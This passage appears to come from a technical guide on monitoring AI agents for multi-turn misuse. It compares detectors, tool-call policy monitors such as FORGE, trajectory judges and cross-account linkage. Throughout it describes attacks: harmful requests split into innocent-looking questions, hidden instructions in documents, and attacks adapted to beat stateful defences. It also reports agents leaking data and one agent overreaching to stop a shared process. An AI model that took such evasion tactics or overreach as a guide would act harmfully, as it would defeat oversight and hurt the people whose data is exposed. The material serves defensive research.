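CRA-Net's drop from 0.993 to 0.829 suggests it had partly memorised the templates. CRA-Net DA's ranking was equally good on both versions. But neither model reliably recognises attack types missing from its training data. When Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on four types and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC was 1.000 for behavioural conditioning but only 0.418 for aggregation leakage and 0.339 for fragmentation, both worse than chance. They don't claim the model works on unfamiliar attacks.

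### Tests on human-written conversations

A dataset can also make a poor detector look perfect. In CoSafe, a public collection of conversations, all 750 gradual attacks have three user turns and all 1,050 other conversations have one. Counting the turns gives an AUROC of 1.0, so the weighted sum's score of 0.9999 on this data doesn't show that it can recognise harm.

Mishra and colleagues then compared the 750 attacks with 132 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT, each with three user turns. The weighted sum's AUROC fell to 0.083, meaning a random harmless conversation scored higher than a random attack about 92% of the time. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to drift, which responds to variety in topics rather than to harm. Ordinary users changed subject more often than the attackers, who mostly pursued one. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC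 to about 0.92, but the detector would then flag people for staying on topic.

The human-written set in the table contains the same 750 attacks and 222 ShareGPT conversations, again with three user turns each. CRA-Net's 0.919 is encouraging because the model had trained only on synthetic sessions. However, the attacks and the harmless conversations still come from different collections, so CRA-Net may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. The threshold from the synthetic data also transferred badly, catching only 20.7% of the attacks and flagging 1.8% of the harmless conversations. Catching 90% of the attacks would require flagging 16.2% of the harmless conversations.

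CRA-Net DA shows how sensitive such a threshold can be. In one test of the version with five types of attack, a threshold of 0.476 flagged all 1,000 harmless ShareGPT conversations, and a threshold of 0.492 flagged none. Mishra and colleagues recommend 0.492, but they chose it using those same conversations, so the zero false-positive rate is not an independent estimate. They also report that the higher threshold caught more attacks (100% compared with 90%), which is impossible for one model on one test set. The 90% may be their calibration target rather than a measurement.

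Llama Guard's fall from 0.996 to 0.695 is another reason not to rely on synthetic tests. Qwen3Guard did best on the human-written attacks. The paper also lists its false-positive rate as 100% at the point where it catches 90% of attacks, which must be wrong because an AUROC of 0.997 allows a few per cent at most.

Mishra and colleagues recommend CRA-Net mainly where transcript guardrails are too slow or where operators want to know which signal caused an alarm. The network takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session, but computing the three signals takes 73 milliseconds a turn, about as long as the 84 milliseconds Llama Guard needs for a whole eight-turn transcript. By turn 128, computing them takes 1.7 seconds because the software starts again from the beginning each time. CRA-Net's speed advantage is clearer against Qwen3Guard, which needs about 1.2 seconds per session on an ordinary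 processor.

### Blocking at the right turn

Even an accurate session score leaves open when to intervene. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the right moment as the earliest turn at which the agent's next reply would complete the information needed to cause harm:

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

Here g is the harmful goal, and xₜ consists of the conversation so far, the user's new message and the reply that the agent has written but not yet sent. Suff equals 1 if xₜ is enough for a capable person to achieve g. For a harmless conversation, t* is infinite. Blocking before t* refuses questions that could still be innocent, but after t* a capable user already has enough to achieve g.

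The definition depends on the reply as well as the question. If the customer asks when the gift's recipient is home, the agent could list the hours, or it could say that the courier will arrange a time with the recipient, without revealing them. A monitor that reads only the customer's messages has the same input in both cases. *Cognitive Firewall* has this limitation for the current turn, because its three checks run before the main model writes a reply.

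Shen and colleagues built a monitor called TurnGate, which reads each reply before the user does and either passes or blocks it. For training data, an automated attacker asked a model a series of questions, adapting them to its answers, until an evaluator judged the answers sufficient. They labelled that turn t*. They also generated harmless conversations with similar technical vocabulary. The full dataset has 16,000 conversations on chemistry and cybersecurity, half of them harmful.

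They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the correct decision for each turn. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for blocking at t* and penalizing it for blocking early, missing t* or blocking a harmless conversation.

The table compares TurnGate with five other monitors on test conversations. Sequential Monitor, a 2025 design by Yueh-Han and colleagues, judges the user's messages so far without reading the replies. The "full-dialogue prompt" asks GPT-5.2 to judge both the messages and the replies. The first column of figures covers harmless conversations, and the others cover harmful ones.

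| Monitor | Harmless, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmful, blocked early | Harmful, blocked at t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.7% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Full-dialogue prompt (GPT-5.2) | 17.4% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| Sequential Monitor (GPT-5.2) | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
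| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard missed most of the harmful conversations here, even in larger versions than Mishra and colleagues tested. A likely reason is that these attacks consist of ordinary technical questions, and the harmless conversations use much the same words. Missing history doesn't explain the result, because both models had the full dialogue. A near-perfect AUROC on one set of conversations doesn't show that a transcript classifier will detect another kind of harm.

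TurnGate has the best balance in the table, but it blocks one in six harmless conversations. Those conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic may be lower. TurnGate also blocks about as many harmful conversations too early as at the right turn. An early block matters less to the shop if the person really is a stalker, but the monitor has to make the same decision when the questions are innocent.

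The comparison only partly supports Shen and colleagues' argument that a monitor must read the replies. With GPT-5.2, the prompt that included the replies missed far more attacks than Sequential Monitor, but it blocked half as many harmless conversations. TurnGate differs from both in training as well as input, and the main comparison doesn't include a version of TurnGate trained without the replies.

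In Shen and colleagues' tests, the model trained on whole-conversation labels scored 0.568 on a combined measure that gives partial credit for early blocks, while the one with plain turn-by-turn training scored 0.361. These figures contradict another of their claims, that training on whole-conversation labels does worse across the board than training on individual turns. Turn-by-turn training scored higher only after they weighted the turns by how serious an error would be (0.610), and adding reinforcement learning raised its score to 0.699.

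In live tests, an attacker that adapted to blocks achieved 26% of the harmful goals after one round of five attempts and nearly 68% after five rounds. The shop could therefore combine a monitor like this with a limit on blocked conversations per customer.

TurnGate also works less well on subjects it wasn't trained on. It missed 20.8% of harmful cybersecurity conversations after training on cybersecurity, and 50.3% after training only on chemistry. For harmful chemistry conversations, it missed 11.8% after training on chemistry and 41.2% after training only on cybersecurity. The shop's risks, such as revealing where someone lives, differ more from both subjects than the subjects differ from each other, so the shop would need its own training examples.

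### Innocent changes of topic

Harmless changes of topic are likely to be the main source of false alarms for any detector that relies on how far a conversation drifts from its opening, because they are so common. A typical customer might report a broken kettle, ask for gift ideas and then change a delivery address, with no harmful intent. This customer would get a higher drift score than someone trying to locate the recipient of a gift, who can stay on the subject of one parcel throughout.

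One remedy is to measure drift from the agent's job instead of from the customer's first message. For systems that answer from retrieved documents, Mishra and colleagues suggest comparing the conversation with recently retrieved text. The shop could compare it with its list of permitted requests, like the one Uber's guardrail checks messages against. Moving from a refund to gift ideas would then count as ordinary, while a request for help with a tax return would stand out. This still wouldn't catch an attack that stays within the agent's job. Mishra and colleagues consider drift a weak signal that shouldn't trigger an intervention on its own.

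A cumulative sum works better than drift from the opening message when the topic changes, provided that its turn scores measure risk. Harmless questions about a new subject score low and reduce the sum, whereas drift stays high for as long as the customer talks about it.

Training and test data should include harmless conversations on sensitive subjects as well as ordinary, varied ones. CRA-Bench's twins match the topics of the attacks, so they test whether a detector reacts to sensitive subjects, but only the ShareGPT conversations showed how badly drift handles ordinary variety. *TRACE* adds harmless dialogues on subjects close to harmful ones to its training data, so that the model learns to avoid needless refusals while learning to detect attacks.

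Mishra and colleagues recommend responding to an alarm first with a warning and a question about the user's intent. If the risk persists, the system can ask for confirmation or a fresh login, then switch to a more cautious model, and end the session only as a last resort. In the gift example, the agent could offer to have the courier contact the recipient directly, which would get an honest customer's gift delivered without telling a stalker when the recipient is home.

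## Rules and monitors for sequences of tool calls

While the customer asks about the gift, the agent looks up a series of orders, and the software can record each lookup with its time, arguments and result. Engineers call the ordered record of an agent's steps in a session its trajectory. In one respect, a trajectory is easier to check than the dialogue. Each tool call has a name and named arguments, so software can compare an email address with a database field without estimating what a sentence means. Some harm also leaves no trace in the dialogue, such as when an agent emails a customer's file to somebody else and then sends the customer a polite, accurate reply.

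### Security automata

Enforcing a rule about sequences requires some memory of earlier actions, though often very little. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the security automaton, a small machine that is always in one of several states. Before each action, the machine looks up its current state and the proposed action in a table. If the table has an entry for them, the action goes ahead and the entry gives the next state. Otherwise the action would break the rule, and Schneider's automaton ends the whole program. Agent software usually blocks only the action.

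*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a version for agents with three parts: an initial state, a function that decides on each proposed tool call, and a function that updates the state after each step. In one example, the state is the set of tools the agent may currently use. Reading untrusted content removes certain tools from the set, and trusted input can add tools. The shop could use this to withdraw the refund tool once the agent has read an email from a stranger.

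A monitor that can only block actions can't enforce every rule. It can enforce "No large refund before a supervisor approves it" by blocking the refund call. It can't enforce "A confirmation email follows every refund" this way, because the email could still come later. If the shop sets a deadline of an hour, the monitor can detect that the email is missing, but there is no action to block, so it has to send the email itself or alert someone.

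### The Chinese Wall and a rule for the shop

Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) is a well-known rule in which past access decides future access. It concerns consultants who advise competing companies. A consultant may start with any company's files, but after reading those of one bank may not open those of a rival bank. In symbols, a consultant may read file f if, for every file g they have already read,

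company(g) = company(f) or industry(g) ≠ industry(f)

A static role can't express this, because the consultant's permissions depend on choices that they haven't made yet.

The shop's customers don't compete with one another, but the shop can still restrict the agent's actions based on what it has already read. For example, it could require approval for every external email after the agent reads the record of a customer other than the one whose case it is handling. The automaton for this rule needs only two states, "open" and "restricted". Suppose a clerk uses the agent to handle a complaint from Ana and also handles a case for Ben.

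| Call | Proposed tool call | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read Ana's order | Open | Allow | Open |
| 2 | Email Ana | Open | Allow | Open |
| 3 | Look up Ben's record | Open | Allow | Restricted |
| 4 | Email Ana | Restricted | Ask for approval | Restricted |

Calls 2 and 4 use the same tool and address, but only call 4 needs approval, because by then Ben's details are in the model's context and could end up in the email. The state stays restricted even if the clerk approves the email, since approval doesn't remove Ben's details from the context. A new session with an empty context would start in the open state.

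Most of the emails this rule holds back will probably be harmless. A clerk who answers several customers in one session would have to approve almost everything, so the shop should start a new session for each case. The shop could also search each email for Ben's details, but the model might paraphrase them. *Kairos* (2026) describes the same difficulty with its monitor, which records what the agent has read but can't observe how the model turns this into an action. When the agent acts, the monitor therefore has to judge again whether the data comes from a trusted source and may go to that destination.

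### Session history in access rules

Several recent access control systems take earlier tool calls into account. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small client inside the agent that sends every tool call to a central server, along with the user's or agent's identity, role and session. An administrator writes rules about the tool, its arguments, the destination and the session history, either in a policy language or by filling in forms. The server can check a single call or a combination of calls. It can apply a fixed rule, consult a language model or send the case to a person.

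The shop's email rule would fit this design. According to Luo and colleagues, connecting an existing agent takes about ten lines of code. They compare AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems but don't measure how many violations it blocks or how many legitimate tasks it disrupts.

Other systems check more specific links between calls. *AgentCap* (2026) issues a token for a call only if the session contains the required earlier steps and no forbidden combination. *ToolFence* (2026) can require an argument to come from an earlier tool's output. For the shop, the order number in a refund request could have to appear in the results of an order lookup from the same session. The software would then block a refund if the model had invented the order number, even if it matched a real order.

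### Tracking what influenced an action

An automaton that reads one shared log can wrongly treat an earlier event as having influenced a later one. For example, one agent might read Ben's record while another, working in parallel, emails Ana. The log lists the read before the email, although the second agent never received Ben's details.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) address this in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* with a reference monitor, a component outside the agent that checks every action before it takes effect. Their system, FORGE, builds a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow connects each event to any later event that may depend on it. Before each action, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that could have influenced it. In the example, no path connects Ben's record to the email to Ana, so FORGE allows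 the email.

Administrators write the rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. One rule reads:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

FORGE blocks an action that sends something outside if both untrusted input and sensitive data have influenced it. It tracks each influence with a label, and further rules pass the labels from an event to any event that depends on it. Suppose an agent summarises a supplier's document that contains hidden instructions, then opens a confidential file and tries to email an outside address. The email receives both labels, so FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, FORGE would allow the email.

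The graph is less useful when a single agent does all the work. FORGE treats each of the model's outputs as dependent on every message in its context. Once Ben's record is in the context, every later email counts as dependent on it, as in the two-state automaton. A more selective rule has to check the action's arguments, for example where the recipient's address came from.

FORGE can also require steps in a certain order. In a test with a coding agent, it blocked the agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit, so a scan that ran before the latest edit didn't count. Frequency limits are more awkward because Datalog has no built-in concept of time, so the administrator has to track timestamps separately.

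### Blocked violations and lost tasks

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE in several settings. In the simplest, an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini had to email a summary of a document that contained instructions to leak secret files. With only a written warning in its prompt, the agent leaked data in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked no data under any of three sets of rules, and it completed the harmless version of the task every time.

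Another test used five agents that together assess drug side effects. Each agent was supposed to obtain approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it. When FORGE blocked a query, it gave the agent the reason, and the agent then requested approval and tried again. The agents still reached the correct answer in every trial with FORGE, though the average trial took 67.3 seconds, compared with 59.4 without it.

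For customer service, FORGE was tested on 164 tasks from the benchmark τ²-Bench, with the written policies of a simulated airline and retailer translated into Datalog. Three models ran each task four times. FORGE raised their average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Blocking can improve results because the benchmark requires agents to follow company policy. An agent that tries to cancel a non-refundable ticket fails the task if the cancellation goes through, but may recover if FORGE stops it.

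Results were less favourable on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Palumbo and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4o on 97 harmless tasks and 949 tasks under attack, and repeated the whole test five times. In every row of the table, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results to keep the agent on task.

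| Additional defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Model selects permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow rules forbid any consequential action once the agent's context contains untrusted content, which prevents much ordinary work, such as paying a bill that arrived by email. The provenance rules instead check whether the user asked for the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. The agent completes nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance rules as under the information-flow rules, but when nobody is attacking, its completion rate is still about 21 percentage points lower than without FORGE.

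The attacks counted as successful include some in which the agent attempted the harmful calls but FORGE blocked them all. Without those attacks, the success rates for the two sets of rules fall to 0.3% and 0.2%. The remaining successes involve the agent's written reply, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

Palumbo and colleagues' conclusion that FORGE preserves task success holds for the customer-service and drug tests but not for AgentDojo. This is probably because the airline's rules describe specific mistakes, while a general defence against hidden instructions has to restrict many actions that are usually fine. The simpler method of letting a model select the permitted tools completed more tasks than either version of FORGE, but more attacks succeeded.

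### Rules learned from past runs

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to learn rules from an agent's behavior, to save the work of writing them by hand. The software records the agent during a trial period of normal use, then builds a control-flow graph, a map of which tools may follow which. If the agent always listed the files in a folder before reading one during the trial, the software later blocks an attempt to read a file without listing the folder first.

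The software also learns which inputs each tool normally receives. It groups similar inputs, then derives a text pattern and numerical limits for each group. One learned rule allows a research agent to read files between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in the recordings. The last part of the rule's text pattern accepts almost any text file, although the paper says the pattern restricts the agent to two folders. An administrator therefore needs to review learned rules as carefully as handwritten ones.

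Abaev and colleagues tested the method on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, they used 60 normal runs for learning and tested on 40 normal runs and 10 violations. The software caught 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 normal runs. With so few violations, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 70% to 97%. In six further normal runs, the model made a mistake of its own, such as inventing a file name, and the software stopped it.

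These results provide little evidence about sequences in particular. Several of the sample violations involve a malformed email address or a forbidden folder, which a check of a single call could catch. The paper also doesn't report results with the control-flow graph switched off. A graph of tool names wouldn't help with the shop's email rule either, because looking up a customer and then sending an email is a normal sequence, and the rule depends on whose record the agent looked up.

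Learned rules will also reject legitimate behaviour that is missing from the recordings. If a type of run makes up a share p of normal use, the chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 60, that is about 4.6% when p = 5% and 55% when p = 1%, so the software will probably miss a pattern that occurs once in a hundred runs. An agent may have many such patterns, and together they can account for a noticeable share of its work. Recording more runs reduces the problem and also makes the learned text patterns more precise. In one example, a pattern based on 10 runs accepted any text, while one based on 60 was much narrower.

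### Behavioural baselines

A behavioural baseline is a looser form of learning. Instead of a list of permitted sequences, the software stores how an agent usually behaves and flags large deviations. A simple measure is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the current value, μ the usual average and σ the standard deviation. Suppose the agent opens an average of 4 customer records in a clerk's session, with a standard deviation of 2. A session with 14 records has a z of 5 and deserves a look. Counts like this are often lopsided, with many small values and a few large ones, so a threshold such as "more than 99.5% of past sessions" may be more reliable than z.

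Baselines for human users don't carry over to agents. According to Help Net Security's report on guidance from SANS and AWS, a coding agent running many processes at once can look suspicious to an older detection system that is working correctly. The guidance advises companies to start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules. While those agents run without a tuned detector, default deny for tool calls protects the company because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

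Thirty days would cover several working weeks and one end of month at the shop, but not the Christmas rush. The number of sessions matters too. A busy agent may produce thousands in a month, while one that staff use twice a day produces about 60, as few as in the AgentGuardian test. The shop also has to check the data for misuse, or a dishonest clerk's habits will become part of the baseline. It may need to rebuild the baseline after changing models, since a new model can use the same tools in a different order.

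### Judging a whole trajectory

A list of sequences or a count of records doesn't show what an agent is trying to achieve. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model it had trained for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company restored limited access after adding new tests, monitoring of action sequences and more control for users. OpenAI argues that a safeguard should consider the outcome a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

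*AgentDoG* (2026) describes a language model that reads a complete trajectory and classifies it as safe or unsafe. In one example, a user asks an agent to send money to Zhang Wei, and the contact list contains three people with that name. The agent guesses that the user means the colleague, and the payment succeeds. The final message reports a completed transfer and looks harmless, but the agent made an error in the middle of the trajectory by not asking which Zhang Wei the user meant.

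The paper defines a trajectory as unsafe if at least one step is unsafe. Read strictly, this would exclude harm from a combination of steps that are each acceptable alone. The definition covers such cases only if the judge considers each step in light of the earlier ones, so that sending an email can count as unsafe because of what the agent read before.

AgentDoG used language models and a library of about 10,000 tools to generate more than 100,000 trajectories, discarded roughly half for poor quality, and fine-tuned small models on the rest. For testing, it used two existing collections, R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, and a new one called ATBench, with 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

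| Model | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (Qwen3-4B) | 92.7% | 81.2% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 67.6% | 48.1% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.8% | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| ShieldAgent | 84.6% | 82.9% | 70.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 56.7% | 37.4% | 12.7% |

Llama Guard caught only 17 of the 250 unsafe trajectories in ATBench. The developers attribute such results to training on chats and single prompts, which rarely contain long series of tool calls. AgentDoG greatly outperformed its base model and matched the much larger GPT-5.2.

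ATBench isn't an independent test, however, because it comes from the same generating process as AgentDoG's training data, although with different tools. GPT-5.2 also had an advantage, because it was one of four models that helped label the trajectories. On the two older collections, AgentDoG leads GPT-5.2 by only one to three points. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, tests guardrails on multi-step tool use, because earlier tests had concentrated on written responses. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) adds trajectories from two widely used agents, OpenClaw and Codex.

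Based on the published figures for ATBench, AgentDoG caught 239 of the 250 unsafe trajectories and wrongly flagged about 25 of the 250 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. At that rate, a company with 18,000 harmless trajectories a day would get 1,800 false alarms daily, though ordinary trajectories may be easier to classify than ATBench's.

A separate version of AgentDoG is meant to explain its verdicts by labeling the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm. On ATBench, it labeled the source correctly in 82.0% of unsafe cases and the harm in 58.4%, but the type of failure in only 32.4%. GPT-5.2 was less accurate on all three. The labels can give an investigator a starting point, but they aren't accurate enough to rely on.

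### Snowflake's two-stage detector

Running a large model on every trajectory is expensive. In October 2026, the data company Snowflake described a detector that uses a large model only on suspicious trajectories. The detector first removes access keys and user identities from the record. A small model then screens every trajectory, and a stronger reasoning model examines those it flags. The reasoning model also receives information about the user's role and permissions. Both models return a decision, the evidence for it, a short explanation and a confidence score.

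Snowflake distinguishes two causes of dangerous activity. In agent overreach, the user has a legitimate goal, but the agent takes actions beyond it. For example, an agent investigating an outage might try to break into another system. In user-directed misuse, a person deliberately uses the agent to cause harm, possibly through a series of innocent-looking requests. The shop would correct or restrict an agent that overreaches, but it would suspend the account of a clerk who uses one to steal data.

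All the results come from Snowflake's own trials. In one, the detector examined about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's security by attacking it. It initially found risky activity for every participant, but issued no alerts after accounting for what they had permission to do. In the other, it examined about 12,000 trajectories from engineers and flagged three people. One case was real because an agent had shut down a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two were ordinary software development that resembled a network scan.

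These trials show that context can prevent false alarms, but they don't show how much misuse the detector would catch. The security testers were authorised, so the correct number of alerts was presumably zero, and a detector that never raised an alert would have done equally well. Context could also cause the detector to miss misuse by a security tester whose harmful actions fall within their permissions. For the engineers, three reasoning models reviewed every trajectory, and people settled the disagreements. This is a reasonable check, but it can miss harm that all three models overlook.

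Snowflake says that in regular use the detector processes about 18,000 internal trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them. That is at most about 36 a day, which a security team could review. The company doesn't say how many of those flags are justified.

### Predictable rules and broader monitors

Written rules give the same result every time, and an administrator can test them before anyone uses the agent, for example by searching Datalog rules for contradictions. When FORGE blocks an action, it can list the facts that led to the decision. None of the learned monitors offers an equally dependable explanation.

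A written rule works only if somebody anticipated the problem. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a policy language with mathematically verified checks, acknowledges that its monitor can't enforce a requirement missing from the policy. The shop's rule covers external email. If the shop later gives the agent a tool for adding notes that customers can read, the agent could disclose Ben's details to Ana in a note, and the rule wouldn't apply until someone extended it. A trajectory judge might recognise the leak without a new rule, because it considers what the agent disclosed and to whom.

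A judge might also miss the leak, or flag a harmless note. Its errors do less harm when it alerts a person than when it stops the agent. With a false-positive rate of 10%, automatic blocking would interrupt one in ten harmless sessions. The shop should block actions mainly on the basis of written rules, at least until it has measured a monitor's errors on its own traffic. It can use the monitor's alerts to find sequences that the rules don't cover. Snowflake's one confirmed case could be the basis for a rule requiring an agent to get approval before it stops a process that other people are using.

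## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

Most of the monitors described so far start each session with an empty record. Suppose the customer who wants to find the recipient of a gift opens four conversations on four days. The agent confirms the recipient's name in the first, then discloses the part of town in the second, the usual hours at home in the third and the street address in the fourth. By Mishra and colleagues' formula for accumulated sensitive information, the last conversation scores (0.35 ÷ 0.70) × (1/4)² = 0.03, and the others score lower. Disclosing all four facts in one conversation would score 1.

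The software has to combine the facts from separate sessions before it computes a score, because the session scores add up to only 0.06. To do this, it needs linkage, the ability to tell that separate sessions or accounts belong to the same party.

### What a per-user record has to hold

The login system links sessions within one account. The record has to store evidence in a form that software can combine later, such as a list of the facts disclosed about each recipient. A count of disclosures wouldn't be enough, because a customer who learns one fact about each of four friends has the same count as the stalker, who has a complete profile of one person.

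Each entry needs a date so that the shop can delete it after a set time. The record should also include the outcome of any earlier review, or staff may investigate the same harmless customer every week.

### Repeated queries to image classifiers

An early version of this idea protected image classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) addresses attackers who alter a picture slightly until a classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can't inspect the model usually has to send it many nearly identical pictures. The series looks unusual even if each picture looks ordinary.

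Chen and colleagues' defence saves each user's pictures for a limited time. When a new picture arrives, the software computes its average distance to the 50 most similar pictures from that user and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. They chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of the classifier's ordinary training pictures. After an alarm, the operator closes the account.

Two existing attacks still succeeded every time against the defence, but they set off an average of 288 and 6,377 alarms per success. An attacker who loses an account at each alarm would need hundreds or thousands of accounts.

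Similarity is also an imperfect sign of abuse. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security camera stills, which resemble one another for innocent reasons. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses the trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms, which depends on how attack and ordinary queries are distributed and on how the defence measures similarity.

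Some later designs compare each picture with those of all users, so a match counts even if it comes from another account. They reject the matching query instead of closing the account, because they assume an attacker can easily open a new one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested two defences with separate records for each account and two with a shared record. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four, although earlier attacks had almost never beaten the best of them. Language agents are a different target, but the result is a good reason not to trust a monitor tested only against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

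### The thirty most suspicious prompts

The parts of a harmful task given to a language model may not resemble one another, so a monitor has to consider what they mean together. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied users who split such a task into innocent-looking questions. To build their benchmark, the researchers had a language model write questions, then kept those that safety-trained models refuse, that weak models get wrong and that strong models without safety training agree on. About 1% met all three criteria, leaving 50 questions on biology and a smaller set on cybersecurity.

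For the detection test, they divided these questions into smaller prompts and did the same with questions from an existing dataset that leading models almost always answer. A detector had to tell the two groups of prompts apart. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 reached an AUC of 0.60, barely better than chance. Its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into answering the forbidden question directly.

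Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama Guard on a fifth of the prompts, which raised its AUC to 0.76 for the divided tasks and 0.89 for the jailbreaks. This training favoured the defender because the same model had written both the training and test prompts. Even so, the detector often failed to recognise a single prompt as part of a harmful task.

They therefore gave it a memory for each user. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scores every prompt, and the software keeps the 30 highest-scoring prompts from all the user's sessions. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts together, from most to least suspicious, and classifies the user as harmful or benign. The service refuses further requests from users classified as harmful.

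A simpler buffer would hold the 30 latest prompts, but routine prompts would then push out older evidence. At the shop, a customer's question about when somebody is home would drop out after 30 routine messages about parcels. Sorting by suspicion keeps the question if the scoring model gave it a high enough score. If that model treats the question as routine, the second model may never receive it.

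Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard as the reader, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a much larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Llama-3-70B was worse at judging single prompts but better at finding a pattern among thirty. The two figures in each pair measure slightly different things, because the first is for ranking prompts and the second is for ranking users.

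A larger share of alarms are false when harmful requests make up a small part of a user's traffic. The table gives this share when the detector caught 90% of harmful cases. The paper calls these figures false-positive rates, but each equals one minus the precision.

| Harmful share of prompts | Single prompts: false alarms | Buffer: false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.5% | 87.0% |
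| 1 in 400 | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 86.1% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 100.0% | 82.6% |

The buffer's figures hardly change from row to row, but this may not be a strength. At a rate of 1 in 4,000, a harmful user with 400 prompts has less than a 10% chance of having sent any harmful prompts. If the histories behind this table were no longer than that, most of them contained no harmful prompts for the buffer to find, and its precision in the last row may simply reflect the proportion of harmful users in the test.

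In every row, at least four out of five alarms were false. An operator with similar results should have a person review each alarm rather than automatically refusing the user's requests, as Brown and colleagues' design does.

### What investigators found by linking sessions

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) summarises an espionage campaign known as GTG-1002, which Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets around the world and divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

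Brown and colleagues add in their 2025 benchmark paper that Anthropic responded in part by banning the accounts involved, but they note that Anthropic's report doesn't specify how the attackers had spread the activity across identities. The case is therefore good evidence for linking the sessions of one account, but weaker evidence for linking accounts. The investigation also took place after the misuse had begun, so the case doesn't show how early an automatic monitor would have raised an alarm.

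The benchmark paper describes a case from an OpenAI report in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities. They used language models at each step of recruitment, such as drafting cover letters and answering interview questions. Many honest applicants make the same requests, so the fraud became visible only across many users' histories.

### Grouping requests from different accounts

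The monitor in the 2026 paper looks for related activity across accounts while the agents are still working. For each request, it takes these steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores the request and its conversation from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. An embedding model converts them into a vector, and the software finds the group of earlier conversations whose centre is most similar. If none is similar enough, it starts a new group.
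3. The software adds the conversation to the group's record, removes duplicates and sorts the entries by suspicion.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or the highest scores in the group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

The software compares each request with the centres of groups of earlier conversations, so if a million conversations fall into 2,000 groups, it makes 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. It rarely calls the language model in the last step, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor.

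Brown and colleagues tested the new monitor on simulated traffic, with cyberattacks split among several accounts and hidden among harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81.1–87.2% of the attacks and refused a request in 2.35–3.09% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75.0%, with a false-positive rate of 2.72%. When the ratio was a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, both with a false-positive rate of 1.47%.

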